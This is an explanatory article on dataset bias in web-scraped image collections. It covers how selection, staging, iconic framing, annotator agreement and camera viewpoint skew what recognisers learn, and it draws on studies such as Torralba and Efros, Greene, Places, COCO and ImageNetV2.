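# Dataset bias in web-scraped image collections: idealised photographs, skewed viewpoints and what models learn from them

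## How web photographs become training data, and what bias means

In image recognition, dataset bias is a systematic difference between the images in a collection and the scenes they stand for. A collection, or dataset, is a set of images gathered to train or test a model, and a recogniser is a trained model that names the object or scene in an image. Since the mid-2000s most collections have come from the web, above all from photo-sharing sites and search engines. Almost everyone who took these pictures did so for reasons other than training a model, such as to remember a holiday or let a flat. Bedrooms in such collections therefore tend to look staged, and a recogniser trained on them may do badly on a bedroom with an unmade bed.

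Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), by the computer vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros. Collections have since grown from thousands or millions of images to billions, but *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) still lists dataset bias as "a significant challenge".

### Training and testing

A recogniser is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds it images that people have already labelled, compares its answers with those labels, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring its answers closer to them. After enough rounds, it labels most of the training images correctly, but it may simply have memorised them. Researchers therefore set some images aside before training and measure the recogniser's accuracy as the share of those images it labels correctly.

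The best-known contest of this kind, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), ran every year from 2010. The organisers published labelled training images and unlabelled test images, entrants ran their recognisers on the test images, and a server scored the answers. The 2012 edition covered 1,000 categories and about 1.4 million images.

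Testing a model on held-out images can show whether it has memorised its training images, but not whether it has learned a skew that both sets share. The two sets usually share all of the skew because they come from the same photographers through the same search. If nearly every umbrella in the collection is open, a recogniser that can identify only open umbrellas will still score well.

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, describe the problem in terms of survey research. The target population is every image the recogniser could meet in use, and its true accuracy is its average accuracy over all of them. A test score estimates that average from a sample, and the usual margins of error hold only if the sample is random. Image collections are not random samples, because their makers choose the categories, decide how many images each should have,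 and fill the quotas with whatever images they can get from search engines or their own cameras. Pollsters call this quota sampling. One of its assumptions is that people who never answer surveys resemble those who do. For photographs, the equivalent assumption is that scenes nobody photographs look like the scenes people do photograph.

The assumption fails often enough to affect results. When Torralba and Efros trained car recognisers on one collection and tested them on others, the average score fell by about half.

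### From a scene to a training image

A few collections recur throughout the research. Caltech-101, from 2004, contains 9,146 pictures of 101 kinds of object. Its makers found the pictures through Google and cleaned the collection by hand. LabelMe, which went online in 2005, contains photographs of whole scenes in which annotators outline the objects and name them in their own words. ImageNet dates from 2009 and had grown to 14 million images by 2014. Its makers collected candidate images from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and from search engines, then paid online workers to check them. YFCC100M contains about 100 million photographs and videos from Flickr.

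The largest collections rely on captions. LAION-400M pairs 400 million web pictures with the text that accompanied them, and DataComp-1B contains more than a billion such pairs. Both are web-scale collections, meaning that they hold at least hundreds of millions of captioned images, which programs crawl from the web and filter mostly without human help. Large collections still differ from one another, despite their variety. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that a network could tell which of three large collections an unseen image came from 84.7 percent of the time.

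Fabbrizzi, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on bias in visual datasets*, trace images from the real world through capture, editing, dissemination and collection, and find that bias can enter at every step. Most scenes are never photographed. In the talk *The Promise and Peril of Big Data*, Efros (2011) gives two reasons for what does get photographed: people like to take pictures on vacation, and they want the results to be "recognizable and/or interesting". Photographers also decide where to stand and what to leave out of the frame, and may tidy the scene first. After cropping and retouching, people choose which pictures to upload, and mostly leave out the dull or blurred ones.

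Software then selects from these pictures. A search engine ranks them by how well they match a search term. Goldman and Tsotsos warn that collectors who take the top results get pictures that are convenient to gather but may not represent the whole category. A crawler that builds a captioned collection can use only pictures published with text.

An annotator or a filter carries out the last step. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes how ImageNet's creators collected and checked their images. They queried search engines with the synonyms of each category in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, added terms from the next broader category, and repeated the queries in several languages. The query set each picture's label before workers reviewed it. Workers then looked over grids of results and marked the pictures that contained the object, and a picture stayed only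 if a "convincing majority" voted for it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) puts the workforce at about 49,000 people in 167 countries.

A majority vote favours pictures that leave no room for doubt. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tried to find out how much that matters. They rebuilt ImageNet out of LAION by choosing pictures on their captions alone, which gave them 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 categories. In almost two-thirds of the categories, the new pictures were less alike than the pictures in ImageNet. Recognisers that had trained on ImageNet lost 5 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on them. The new pictures do not seem to have been harder in themselves, since CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, scored within about two points on both sets. (CLIP may have had an advantage here, because Shirali and Hardt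 also used it to choose the captions.)

Their best evidence comes from ImageNetV2, a later remake of the ImageNet test images. Its three versions differ in the share of annotators who accepted each picture. The pictures were about as varied as the caption-based set in the version where that share averaged 73 percent, but less varied, and closer to ImageNet, in the version where it averaged 93 percent. This suggests that stricter agreement among annotators goes with a narrower category, even when the pictures come from the same source.

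The contrast is slightly less sharp than this because, before releasing LAION-400M, the LAION team used CLIP to discard pairs whose picture and text matched poorly. This filter probably removed some pictures because their subject was small or half-hidden.

### The selection function

One expression covers the whole chain. Let p(x | y) be the distribution of everyday scenes that contain an object of category y, where everyday scenes are what people see in ordinary life, whether or not anyone would photograph it. Let s(x) be the chance that someone photographs scene x and that the picture survives every later step. The collection's distribution for the category is then

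q(x | y) = s(x) · p(x | y) / Z

where Z is the average of s over the everyday scenes of that category. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) treats the general case, in which a selection probability turns the distribution of a population into the distribution of a sample. If s were the same for every scene, q would equal p, and even a tiny collection would be fair in the long run. All the skew comes from variation in s.

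The function is the product of four probabilities: that someone takes the picture, that they upload it once taken, that a search then returns it, and that an annotator or filter keeps it. Mild preferences therefore compound, so if each step favours open umbrellas over furled ones by two to one, the whole process favours them by sixteen to one.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects a test score. If one in ten of the umbrellas people see is open, the sixteenfold preference means that 64 percent of the umbrellas in the collection are open. A recogniser that correctly identifies 95 percent of open umbrellas and 60 percent of furled ones would then score about 82 percent on held-out images from the collection, but just under 64 percent on the umbrellas people see in everyday life.

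If a(x) is the recogniser's accuracy on scene x, its average accuracy is higher on the collection than on everyday scenes by Cov(s, a) / Z, where s(x) is the chance that scene x is selected and Z is the average of s. This gap is positive when the recogniser is more accurate on the kinds of scene that are more likely to be selected, and training on the collection tends to make it so. Gathering twice as many pictures through the same chain doubles s everywhere, which doubles both the covariance and Z and leaves the gap unchanged.

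Random sampling error behaves differently. Any twenty umbrellas differ from another twenty by luck, and the luck evens out as the sample grows. Hoiem, in *Data Bias and Fair ML*, a university lecture, gives the statistician's way to tell the two apart: a biased estimate stays off the true value "even with infinite samples". Goldman and Tsotsos take from survey statistics a formula that contains both effects. For a population of N images and a test sample of n, the expected squared error of the test score is

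E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here ρ is the correlation, across the population, between an image's presence in the sample and the recogniser's success on it, and σ² is the variance of that success. Under random sampling, E[ρ²] is 1/(N − 1), and the formula reduces to the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. If E[ρ²] is 0.01, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, a test on half of the population is no more accurate than a test on 100 randomly chosen images. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a non-random opinion survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of 10.

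They conclude that accuracy on held-out images has little statistical foundation, but their argument rests on a worst case. Nobody can work out ρ from the sample itself, so the score may be close to the truth but isn't guaranteed to be, and the only way to find out is to test on other images. They also limit the claim to uses in which someone must show that a failure rate is below a set threshold.

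If the probability s(x) of selecting each image were known, one could correct for the selection by weighting images in proportion to 1/s(x), so that rarely chosen scenes count more. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) describes this re-weighting for covariate shift, the case where selection depends on the image and not on its label. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) illustrates the underlying problem with a survey on a city's main square, which reaches mostly people who live in the centre. The pollster can give more weight to the few visitors from the outskirts, but no weighting can recover the views of people who never come into town. The theory therefore assumes that everyone has some chance of selection. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that web photographs break this assumption, because a picture that is not on the internet cannot be selected.

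### Four kinds of bias

Torralba and Efros classify skew by how it arises. Selection bias is skew in the choice of scenes and objects in a collection. For example, one collection has more street scenes and another more nature scenes, and a keyword search returns only certain types of picture. In these cases, s(x) varies from scene to scene.

Capture bias is skew in how photographers show an object, through viewpoint, framing, lighting and camera settings. The object is almost always in the middle of the picture, and nearly all the mugs that Google's image search returned in 2011 had their handles on the right. The selection function can also describe most capture bias if x stands for a view, meaning a scene from a particular spot in a particular light. Exposure and retouching fit less well because they alter a picture instead of selecting it.

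Label bias arises when categories are vague or when annotators give the same thing different names, such as "grass" and "lawn". LabelMe is especially prone to it because annotators choose their own names. In the notation above, label bias is a problem with y rather than x.

Negative set bias is skew in the images used as examples of what a category is not. Nearly all boats in photographs are on water. Unless the training images also include plenty of rivers, lakes and open sea without boats, the recogniser may learn to identify boats by the water around them. Torralba and Efros thought this bias got the least attention of the four.

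These categories overlap. An annotator can add to selection bias by discarding a photograph of a half-hidden chair, or to label bias by labelling the chair a "stool". Fabbrizzi and colleagues include capture bias in a broader "framing bias", which also covers the message that a composition conveys, and they treat negative set bias as partly selection bias and partly label bias.

Wrong labels overlap with these biases but are not the same thing. Label bias as defined above also includes any labelling error, whereas the person who writes "lawn" has made no error. Scattered mistakes act like noise, but mistakes with a common cause skew the data in one direction, which is bias by any definition. Shirali and Hardt found an example when they searched captions for cougars. WordNet lists "puma" as a synonym, but web captions with that word mostly concern the sportswear brand, so without a check on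 meaning the category would have filled with the brand's products.

Social stereotyping concerns how pictures portray groups of people. It can arise from the same chain that skews a collection. For example, a collection in which brides and grooms wear only Western clothes misrepresents both weddings and people. But stereotyping and skew can also occur separately. Fabbrizzi and colleagues mention COCO, a collection of some 328,000 images, in which kitchen objects tended to appear with women. They trace the pattern to the real division of household work, which a fair sample of kitchens would also show. A collection of only open umbrellas is badly skewed but doesn't stereotype anyone.

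### Biased relative to what?

All of this assumes an everyday distribution of images to compare with. Torralba and Efros concede that it makes little sense to talk about an unbiased picture of the visual world without specifying an observer and a task. They remark that a wandering human and a wandering bird perceive quite different visual realities. Their chosen observer is a person in the environments that people typically encounter, and the task is to detect common objects.

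Other researchers measure bias against different standards. In *Is My Dataset Biased?*, Saenko calls a collection biased when it fails to represent the data that the model will meet later, as when a pedestrian detector learns from people on the sidewalk and then meets jaywalkers. By that definition, a set of web photographs could be nearly unbiased for a program that sorts web photographs and very biased for a household robot. Shirali and Hardt suggest that the frequency of each category in their caption-based set reflects its natural frequency on the web "and likely worldwide". But a category's frequency on the web does not establish its frequency worldwide. A caption exists only where somebody took a picture and thought it worth posting, so a search by caption can avoid annotators' preferences but still reflect those of photographers. Everyday scenes are the stricter standard, and the right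 one for asking how well pictures represent what people see.

Measuring a collection's bias properly would require comparing it with the real visual world, but Torralba and Efros observe that the comparison sample would itself be a dataset and might be biased too. Narrow domains can avoid this problem by keeping a complete archive, which doesn't exist for kitchens or streets. A hospital, for example, can keep every X-ray it takes in a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, that archive works as a random sample for that hospital, though Goldman and Tsotsos add that extending it to the hospital next door requires a further assumption.

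Efros's talk illustrates this by showing Paris first through Flickr, then through Google Street View, then through a set headed "My Paris". The same sequence appears in the 2011 slides for *CSE 590V*, a University of Washington computer vision seminar, where the third set is titled "Sampled Alyosha's Paris", after Efros's nickname. The Flickr set depends on what visitors and residents thought worth photographing and sharing. Street View removes the photographer's taste because the camera car records whatever it passes, but it shows the city from the road and rarely from indoors. A personal sample can include kitchens and stairwells, but it covers only the places one man went. Each set would reveal skews in the other two, and none could serve as a neutral reference.

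The seminar slides also separate bias that "is in the world" from bias that comes from collecting. Boats spend most of their time on water, so a fair sample would show them there, and that regularity belongs to p. To illustrate collection bias, the slides show mugs from Google next to mugs from LabelMe, where a mug is usually one object among many in a larger scene. A regularity that appears in one source but not the other probably belongs to s.

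Comparing image collections reveals a bias only if the collections differ in it, so it may not reveal capture bias. Torralba and Efros suspected that this bias might be much the same in every collection, because photographers tend to photograph objects in similar ways.

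## Staged rooms and iconic objects

Photographers share habits in what they show as well as how they show it. Someone who photographs a bedroom may make the bed first, and someone who needs a picture of a bedroom will probably choose one that looks the way people think a bedroom should. Idealisation of content means tidying or staging a scene for the camera, or picking it because it is a good example of its kind. Choosing a canonical view, the viewpoint from which people prefer to see or picture a thing, is separate because it does not change the scene itself.

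### Bedrooms on the web

Torralba used bedrooms as an example in a 2017 talk. Joho the Blog's *Antonio Torralba on machine vision, human vision* (2017) paraphrases him as saying that anyone who trains a model on the bedrooms in Google Images is training it on "idealized photos, not real world". A slide in University of Michigan's *Lecture 25*, credited to Isola, Torralba and Freeman, makes the same point with student bedrooms, which have a reputation for mess. It shows training data titled "What Google thinks are student bedrooms" beside a separate set of test data. Online photos of kitchens seem to be similarly idealised. Kaptur's *Biases in photography* describes the kitchens in them as always clean, empty and modern, and often Western European in design.

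These are observations rather than counts. Anyone can repeat the search, but the results will vary with the search engine, country and day, and they come with no sample of real bedrooms for comparison.

This probably reflects who posts photographs and why. People who put pictures on Flickr "primarily wanted to post nice pictures", according to TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019). Letting agents, hotels and furniture shops also publish pictures of bedrooms, and they have nothing to gain from showing an unmade bed. People rarely have a reason to photograph the ordinary bedrooms they sleep in.

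In *Statistics of high-level scene context*, Greene (2013) studied which objects appear in which kinds of scene. Four people, including Greene, outlined and named 48,167 objects in 3,499 photographs of 16 kinds of scene, half of them indoor. The indoor photographs came from the web, and Greene describes them as largely "highly idealized environments from real estate websites".

The list of objects fits that description. Paintings appeared in 64 percent of the bedrooms, nightstands in 62 percent and bouquets in 40 percent, just ahead of dressers. Bouquets also appeared in 66 percent of the dining rooms. Both bouquet figures seem high for rooms in daily use. No garment is among the ten most common bedroom labels, so no single kind of clothing can have appeared in more than about 39 percent of the bedrooms.

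Greene then repeated the analysis on 1,220 pictures from LabelMe, whose users can upload their own photographs. These pictures looked less stylised, as if people had been "snapping views of their own offices, kitchens and streets". Object frequencies were very similar in the two sets, but the web-gathered pictures repeated the same combinations of objects more often, and a classifier could more easily tell their kinds of scene apart.

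One of Greene's classifiers used only six quantities, such as the number of objects, their average size and how regularly they were spaced. On the web-gathered set, it identified the type of scene correctly 61 percent of the time. When Greene trained it on that set and tested it on the LabelMe pictures, it was right 17 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for guessing. Staging can't explain the whole drop, because the figures also include outdoor scenes. In addition, other people had labelled the LabelMe pictures without Greene's rules, so the two sets differed in what counted as an object.

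The close match in object frequencies is weaker evidence against idealisation than it looks, because much of the difference between staged and lived-in rooms is in the state and arrangement of objects that both contain, which a list of objects doesn't record. A made bed and an unmade one both count as "bed", and a dresser counts the same whether its drawers are shut or overflowing.

Greene also warns that the two sets may share a bias, because both contain only scenes that people found "remarkable enough to photograph and share on the web". The LabelMe rooms are more ordinary than those on property sites, but they are not a representative sample of everyday rooms.

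### How a preference becomes a majority

The selection function shows how strong the effect could be. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 20 percent of bedrooms are tidy at any given moment, and that a picture of a tidy bedroom is 16 times as likely to end up online as a picture of an untidy one. For every 100 bedrooms, the 20 tidy ones then count for 20 × 16 = 320 and the 80 untidy ones for 80, so tidy rooms make up 320/400, or 80 percent, of the collection. In general, if a share p of rooms is tidy and a tidy room is r times as likely to be uploaded, the tidy share of the collection is

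rp / (rp + 1 − p)

The effect is easier to see in terms of odds. The odds that a real bedroom is tidy are one to four, and the preference multiplies them by 16, to four to one. If a search engine then favours tidy rooms by another factor of two, the odds become eight to one. The tidy share rises from 80 percent to 89, which cuts the share of untidy rooms almost in half, from 20 percent to 11.

The shortage of untidy rooms matters more than it appears from the percentages, because untidy rooms probably vary more than tidy ones. Made beds, for example, look much alike. A recogniser needs more examples to learn a varied group than a uniform one, but these collections contain fewer images of untidy rooms.

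Staging can produce the same collection without any preference in uploading. Suppose again that 20 percent of bedrooms are tidy, but that every bedroom is equally likely to be photographed and three out of four people with an untidy room clean it first. The collection then contains the 20 percent that were already tidy and another 60 percent tidied for the camera, which again makes 80 percent. Nobody could tell from the pictures alone whether people had preferred to upload tidy rooms or had cleaned untidy ones first.

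A selection function describes only which everyday scenes get into the collection, whereas staging changes the scene before the photographer takes the picture. If someone has only put the laundry in the wardrobe, the room still looks as it does on some other days. But a show home with matching cushions and a tray of croissants on the bed may hardly ever occur in everyday life. Giving rare pictures more weight does not correct for these added scenes.

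### Searching for a messy bedroom

One remedy is to vary the search terms. *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database*, by Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues, describes how researchers at MIT and Princeton gathered Places, a collection of scene images for training recognisers. They took a list of scene categories from an earlier collection called SUN and combined each category name with 696 common adjectives, picked by hand, including "messy", "spare", "sunny" and "desolate". They then sent the resulting phrases to Google Images, Bing Images and Flickr. The paper's examples include "messy kitchen", "stylish kitchen", "teenage bedroom" and "romantic bedroom".

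The collection's creators varied their search phrases for two reasons. They wanted more pictures, since an image search returns a limited number for each phrase and a new phrase brings up new ones. They also wanted more varied pictures. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), who describe a later version of the collection, likewise say that they varied the queries to increase the diversity of visual appearances. A search for "bedroom" keeps ranking the same sort of room first, whereas a search for "messy bedroom" gives a higher rank to pictures that show a heap of clothes.

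The searches for the 2014 version had returned more than 40 million images by the time of publication, and online workers had checked and approved just over 7 million of them, in 476 categories, over two rounds. Workers saw one picture at a time with a question such as whether it showed a living room. The default answer was No in the first round and Yes in the second, when workers could remove any remaining mistakes. The researchers added 60 SUN pictures with known answers to every 750 pictures, and kept a worker's answers only if at least 90 percent of those 60 were right. This was a sensible guard against careless work, but it also meant that workers' judgements of what a bedroom looks like had to match SUN's labels.

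To find out whether Places really was more varied, Zhou and colleagues adapted a measure from ecology, where the Simpson index gives the chance that two random individuals in an ecosystem belong to the same species. For two collections A and B, they define the diversity of A relative to B as

1 − P( d(a₁, a₂) < d(b₁, b₂) )

Here a₁ and a₂ are random pictures from A, b₁ and b₂ are random pictures of the same category from B, and d is the visual distance between two pictures. The score is high when two random pictures from A are seldom more alike than two from B. No agreed formula for visual distance exists, so the researchers had people judge it. Workers saw 12 pairs of pictures, four pairs from each of Places, ImageNet and SUN, and chose the pair that looked most alike. The experiment covered the 88 categories shared by the three collections.

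The workers chose a pair from SUN half of the time and a pair from Places 17 percent. The resulting diversity scores were 0.83 for Places, 0.67 for ImageNet and 0.50 for SUN. If the three collections had been equally varied, each would have scored 0.67.

So Places was the most varied of the three, and the adjectives very likely helped, although the experiment did not compare pictures found with and without them. A more varied collection isn't necessarily more accurate. "Romantic bedroom" adds as much variety as "messy bedroom", and the list of adjectives does not reflect how often rooms are messy or romantic. The method also finds a messy room only if the word "messy" is somehow attached to it, and people who use the word may be showing off an extreme case. There is no adjective that anyone would search for to find mild disorder, such as a jumper on the chair and yesterday's glass by the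 bed.

The adjectives help with later correction, because if a query finds even a few thousand untidy rooms, those pictures can be re-weighted. But they did not make Places neutral. When Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the three collections, using equal numbers of pictures, each classifier did best on test pictures from its own collection.

### Iconic photographs

Photographs of single objects can be idealised in the same way as photographs of staged rooms. An iconic photograph shows one object or scene that is large, centred, unobstructed and typical of its kind. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes the COCO collection, which was built largely to get away from such pictures. The paper distinguishes iconic pictures of objects, with one large object in the middle, from iconic pictures of scenes, which show a place from a standard viewpoint and often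 without people. All other pictures are non-iconic. In these, a chair may be half under a table, or a mug may be a few pixels wide at the back of a kitchen.

"Microsoft COCO: Common Objects in Context" reports that a Flickr search for "dog" tends to return large, centred dogs, while a search for two things at once, such as "dog" and "car", returns many more non-iconic pictures. These usually contained several other kinds of object as well. Only about 10 percent of the pictures in COCO show just one of its categories, compared with over 60 percent in ImageNet's detection set.

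The pair search works because it brings in objects that nobody was looking for. A photographer who wanted a dog in a car would have made sure the dog looked right, but a bicycle that happened to be behind it could be dirty, cropped or the wrong way round and still get into the collection.

SUN shows the same effect on a larger scale. For *SUN Database*, Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues (2014) searched for pictures of places instead of objects, and annotators then outlined whatever objects appeared in them. They measured an object's size as the share of the picture covered by a box drawn around it. The average over categories was 36 percent in ImageNet's detection set, 24 percent in PASCAL (an older collection of labelled objects) and 9 percent in SUN. The average fork in SUN covers 0.09 percent of the picture. Forks are a reasonable test because people mostly see them on a table across a room,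 and rarely so close that they look as big as a dinner plate.

This comparison is imperfect because SUN's annotators labelled everything they could, down to knobs and price tags, while those for ImageNet and PASCAL labelled only objects from a fixed list. But the difference is too large to dismiss. Xiao and colleagues found that 94 percent of SUN's object categories are smaller, on average, than the typical object in ImageNet.

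Collecting images by scene therefore avoids much of the selection of individual objects, but the scenes themselves are now selected. For example, SUN includes a bedroom photograph because a search for bedrooms returned it, and the lamp in the photograph just happened to be in the room.

*What makes an Image Iconic?* (Zhang, Larlus and Perronnin, 2014) examines which properties lead people to call a picture iconic. The study used Flickr photographs of 200 bird species because other researchers had already marked each bird's position and which of its 15 body parts were visible. Thirty-two people who were not bird experts saw five pictures of one species at a time and rated each as bad, fair or good, according to whether they would use it to show somebody what the species looks like.

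The raters agreed with one another moderately. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation, the correlation between pairs of raters was about 0.49. Zhang and colleagues then correlated the ratings with various properties of the pictures:

| Property of the picture | Correlation with the rating |
|---|---|
| Share of the picture that the bird fills | 0.30 |
| How confidently a classifier assigns it to its species | 0.23 |
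| Predicted beauty, by a model trained on animal photographs | 0.19 |
| Number of visible body parts | 0.16 |
| Predicted memorability | 0.11 |
| Similarity to the average picture of the species | 0.11 |
| Distance from the centre of the picture | 0.10 |

The bird's size in the picture mattered most. Ratings rose until the bird filled around 85 percent of the picture and then fell slightly, perhaps because viewers want to see some surroundings. No single property explains much about the ratings, but a weighted combination of all the approaches reached 0.46, predicting them nearly as well as one rater predicts another.

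The weak result for centring is surprising, because most definitions of an iconic picture include centring. The reason may be that nearly all the people who upload a bird photograph have already tried to put the bird near the middle, so the raters had few badly placed birds to mark down. Zhang and colleagues point out that iconicity is relative for this reason, and that a picture may look more iconic among random snapshots of birds than among pictures that people thought good enough for Flickr. They did not test viewpoint directly, because a bird's head and body can face different ways. The study covers only birds, apart from some examples with planes and shoes that the researchers judged by eye.

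Berg and Berg had earlier linked iconicity to size and position, but they had told their raters to consider both. Zhang and colleagues gave no such instruction, and size still mattered most. Their raters wanted pictures for teaching a beginner, for which a large, handsome and fully visible bird is a good choice. The same preference is a problem in a collection meant to represent all sightings of a bird, because in most of them the bird is distant, partly hidden by a branch or visible only briefly.

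### What annotators keep

Annotators apply a similar preference without being told to, because clear pictures receive votes more easily. Sometimes explicit rules exclude pictures altogether. SUN's makers removed very blurry or otherwise unusual pictures, such as aerial views, before anyone checked the categories.

The clearest evidence on how this affects accuracy comes from ImageNetV2, a remake of ImageNet's test set in three versions with different levels of annotator agreement. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected the images from Flickr, put 10,000 in each version and tested many classifiers on all three.

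The recognisers scored about 12 percentage points lower than on the original test images when tested on the set where an average of 73 percent of annotators had accepted each picture. They scored about 3 points lower on the set where the average was 85 percent, and about 2 points higher where it was 93 percent. The recognisers were the same each time and the candidate pictures came from the same searches, so a change in how strongly annotators agreed was enough to move the average score by 14 points.

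Some of that change is unrelated to idealisation. Annotators disagree about a picture when the object is tiny or half hidden, but also when two categories are hard to tell apart or the label is wrong. A recogniser marked wrong on a mislabelled picture may have identified the object correctly. Still, clutter and partial views also lower agreement, so a strict threshold removes pictures with those features along with the mislabelled ones.

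The 73 percent set caused the most argument because Recht and colleagues had built it to match the original images in annotator agreement, and a drop of 12 points was hard to explain if the match was good. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) replied in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the match was worse than it looked. Only about ten people had judged each picture, so the share who accepted it was a noisy estimate of the share who would accept it in a very large group.

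This kind of noise creates a bias. If 60 percent of all annotators would accept a picture, a panel of ten will give it eight or more votes about one time in six, by luck. The new candidates from Flickr were generally less clear than the pictures in ImageNet, so they included many such pictures, and some got into the new set by luck. As a result, the new set's true agreement was lower than ImageNet's, even though the recorded agreement matched. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

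People sometimes present their reply as a defence of the recognisers, and it is one in the sense that the new test was harder than its makers intended. But if a small, hidden difference in annotator agreement accounts for most of the lost accuracy, a recogniser's score depends heavily on how clear a picture had to be to get into the test.

Shirali and Hardt attribute the greater variety of their caption-based ImageNet to the information used to select the images. An annotator looking at a picture can respond to anything in it, such as the size of the object or an untidy background, while a program that searches captions can use only the text.

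When a search selects pictures by caption alone, every picture with the same caption has the same chance of being selected, whatever it looks like. The search can change how often each caption appears in the collection, but pictures that share a caption stay as varied as they were on the web. Shirali and Hardt call the caption an information bottleneck. If a spotless room and a squalid one both carry the caption "my new bedroom", a caption search is equally likely to select either.

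Searching by caption favours pictures of bedrooms over pictures of other subjects taken in bedrooms, because people write captions about what they consider the subject of a picture. A photograph of a child on an unmade bed probably has a caption about the child, so a search for bedrooms misses it, although it shows a bedroom as people really live in it.

### Typical, frequent and ideal

A picture can be typical of its category but show something rare in life, so it is not enough to say that collections contain typical pictures and leave out unusual ones. Greene discusses an example from experimental psychology. In a study of how backgrounds affect recognition, the experimenters chose a sand castle as the object that belongs on a beach. A sand castle is unsurprising there, but most beaches don't have one. A moose in a forest is a similar case. Greene criticises experimenters for measuring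 how *plausible* an object is in a scene and treating it as how *probable* it is.

A scene is frequent if people often encounter it, typical if they judge it to be a good example of its category, and ideal if it is how they would like such a scene to be. These properties are easy to confuse because they often coincide. A chair with four legs and a back, for example, is frequent, typical and perfectly satisfactory. The show home with the croissants is ideal but rare. A bedroom with an unmade bed is surely frequent, but people may well rate it as a poorer example than one with a made bed, and few would call it ideal.

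Xiao and colleagues measured typicality on a large scale. They told online workers that the aim was to choose illustrations for a dictionary. Each worker read the name and definition of a kind of scene, looked at 20 pictures of it, and picked the three best and the three worst examples. The score of a picture is

(best votes − 0.9 × worst votes) / number of times shown

A picture that appeared 12 times and was voted among the best six times and among the worst once would score about 0.43. In all, 935 people completed about 77,000 rounds covering 706 categories. They picked the same image as both best and worst in only 2 percent of rounds, compared with the 40 percent expected by chance, so they were not choosing at random.

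The scores show that people can rank bedrooms as examples of bedrooms, but not why a bedroom ranks high. A good dictionary illustration might be a room that resembles most bedrooms, one that is easy to make out at a small size, or just a nice room. The instructions allow all three interpretations, so the scores mix typicality with idealness. They can't measure how common such rooms are, because every picture came through an image search.

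The bird study suggests that an iconic picture of a species differs from an average one. People's ratings correlated only weakly (0.11) with a picture's similarity to the average for its species, though the averages were rough because there were only about 30 training pictures per species. The ratings correlated about twice as strongly with a classifier's confidence, which depends on what distinguishes a species from the other 199. The raters seem to have preferred pictures that show the distinguishing features clearly, whether or not birds are usually seen that way.

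Measuring how often people encounter different kinds of place requires data from outside the web. In a small study by Xiao and colleagues, seven people, including two co-authors, recorded what kind of place they were in every half hour, for a total of 284 hours. They named 54 kinds of place, and the time they spent in each was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, from most to least common. The number of pictures per category in SUN followed a different curve. Xiao and colleagues explain the number of pictures by how common a place is, how often people photograph it and share the result, and how often they label it with the category's name. Living rooms are common, often photographed and shared, and often labelled as living rooms. Aeroplane cabins are poorly represented, partly because people who take pictures on a plane don't necessarily label them "airplane cabin".

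The diary recorded which rooms people were in but not the state of the rooms. The same method could cover this if people noted at random moments whether the bed was made, and a head-mounted camera could record it without relying on their honesty. Seven volunteers are also too few to generalise from. But the method counts everyday scenes, whereas every other study here starts from pictures that somebody chose to take.

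Bias lies in the proportions of a collection, so a single picture of something typical but rare can't be biased. If one beach in a thousand has a sand castle, a fair collection of a hundred thousand beaches contains about a hundred sand castles, and leaving them out would also be an error. A collection in which a third of the beaches have sand castles misrepresents beaches, even if each picture looks reasonable, and an annotator who checks the pictures one at a time has no reason to reject any of them.

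Parents and field guides teach successfully with iconic pictures, but their pupils also draw on other experience. A child who learns the word "bedroom" from a picture book has already slept in one and knows about the laundry on the floor. A recogniser that starts from nothing learns only from the collection, which must supply both clear examples and the range of ordinary cases. A held-out test may not reveal a lack of ordinary cases, since recognisers classify typical scenes correctly and with high confidence, according to an earlier study by Ehinger and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues cite.

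## Viewpoint, framing and camera settings

Even when nobody has staged a scene, photographers choose where to stand and how to set the camera, and they tend to make similar choices. In the standard example, Torralba and Efros found that mugs in Google's results almost always had their handles on the right. A mug has no left or right side of its own, so each photographer could have put the handle on the left by shooting from the opposite side.

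This observation is one sentence in a list of tips for people who build collections, and Torralba and Efros do not mention how many mugs they looked at. The University of Washington seminar slides that show Google's mugs don't give numbers either. Counting the handles would be quick, but nobody seems to have published a count or repeated the search on a later version of Google. The skew was probably obvious on the page they saw, but its size is unknown, and so is how far it carries over into training collections.

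A count would also need a baseline from everyday scenes. Right-handed people often put a mug down with its handle on their right, so these scenes may favour right-facing handles too. But anyone sitting opposite sees the handle on the left, and the handles of mugs in a cupboard or sink can point in any direction.

### Six numbers for a view

Six numbers describe a camera's view of an object. Azimuth is the angle around the object, usually starting from its front. Elevation is the angle above the horizontal, so 0 degrees is level with the object and 90 degrees is directly overhead. These two angles and the distance to the object give the camera's position. In-plane rotation is the roll of the camera around its line of sight, which makes the object lean in the picture. The last two numbers give the object's horizontal and vertical position in the frame, and both are zero when the object is centred.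 Occlusion, where part of the object is hidden, depends on these numbers and on what else is in the scene, because both the object itself and other things can block the view.

People don't see objects evenly from all directions, so a collection that covers all directions evenly can still be biased relative to everyday views. In such a collection, the share of pictures with elevations between a and b would be (sin b − sin a) / 2, or 17 percent for the band from level to 20 degrees above. Someone whose eyes are 80 centimetres higher than a mug looks down at it at 58 degrees from half a metre away, and at 15 degrees from three metres away. Since people mostly look at mugs within reach, everyday views of mugs are probably steep, and very few are from below.

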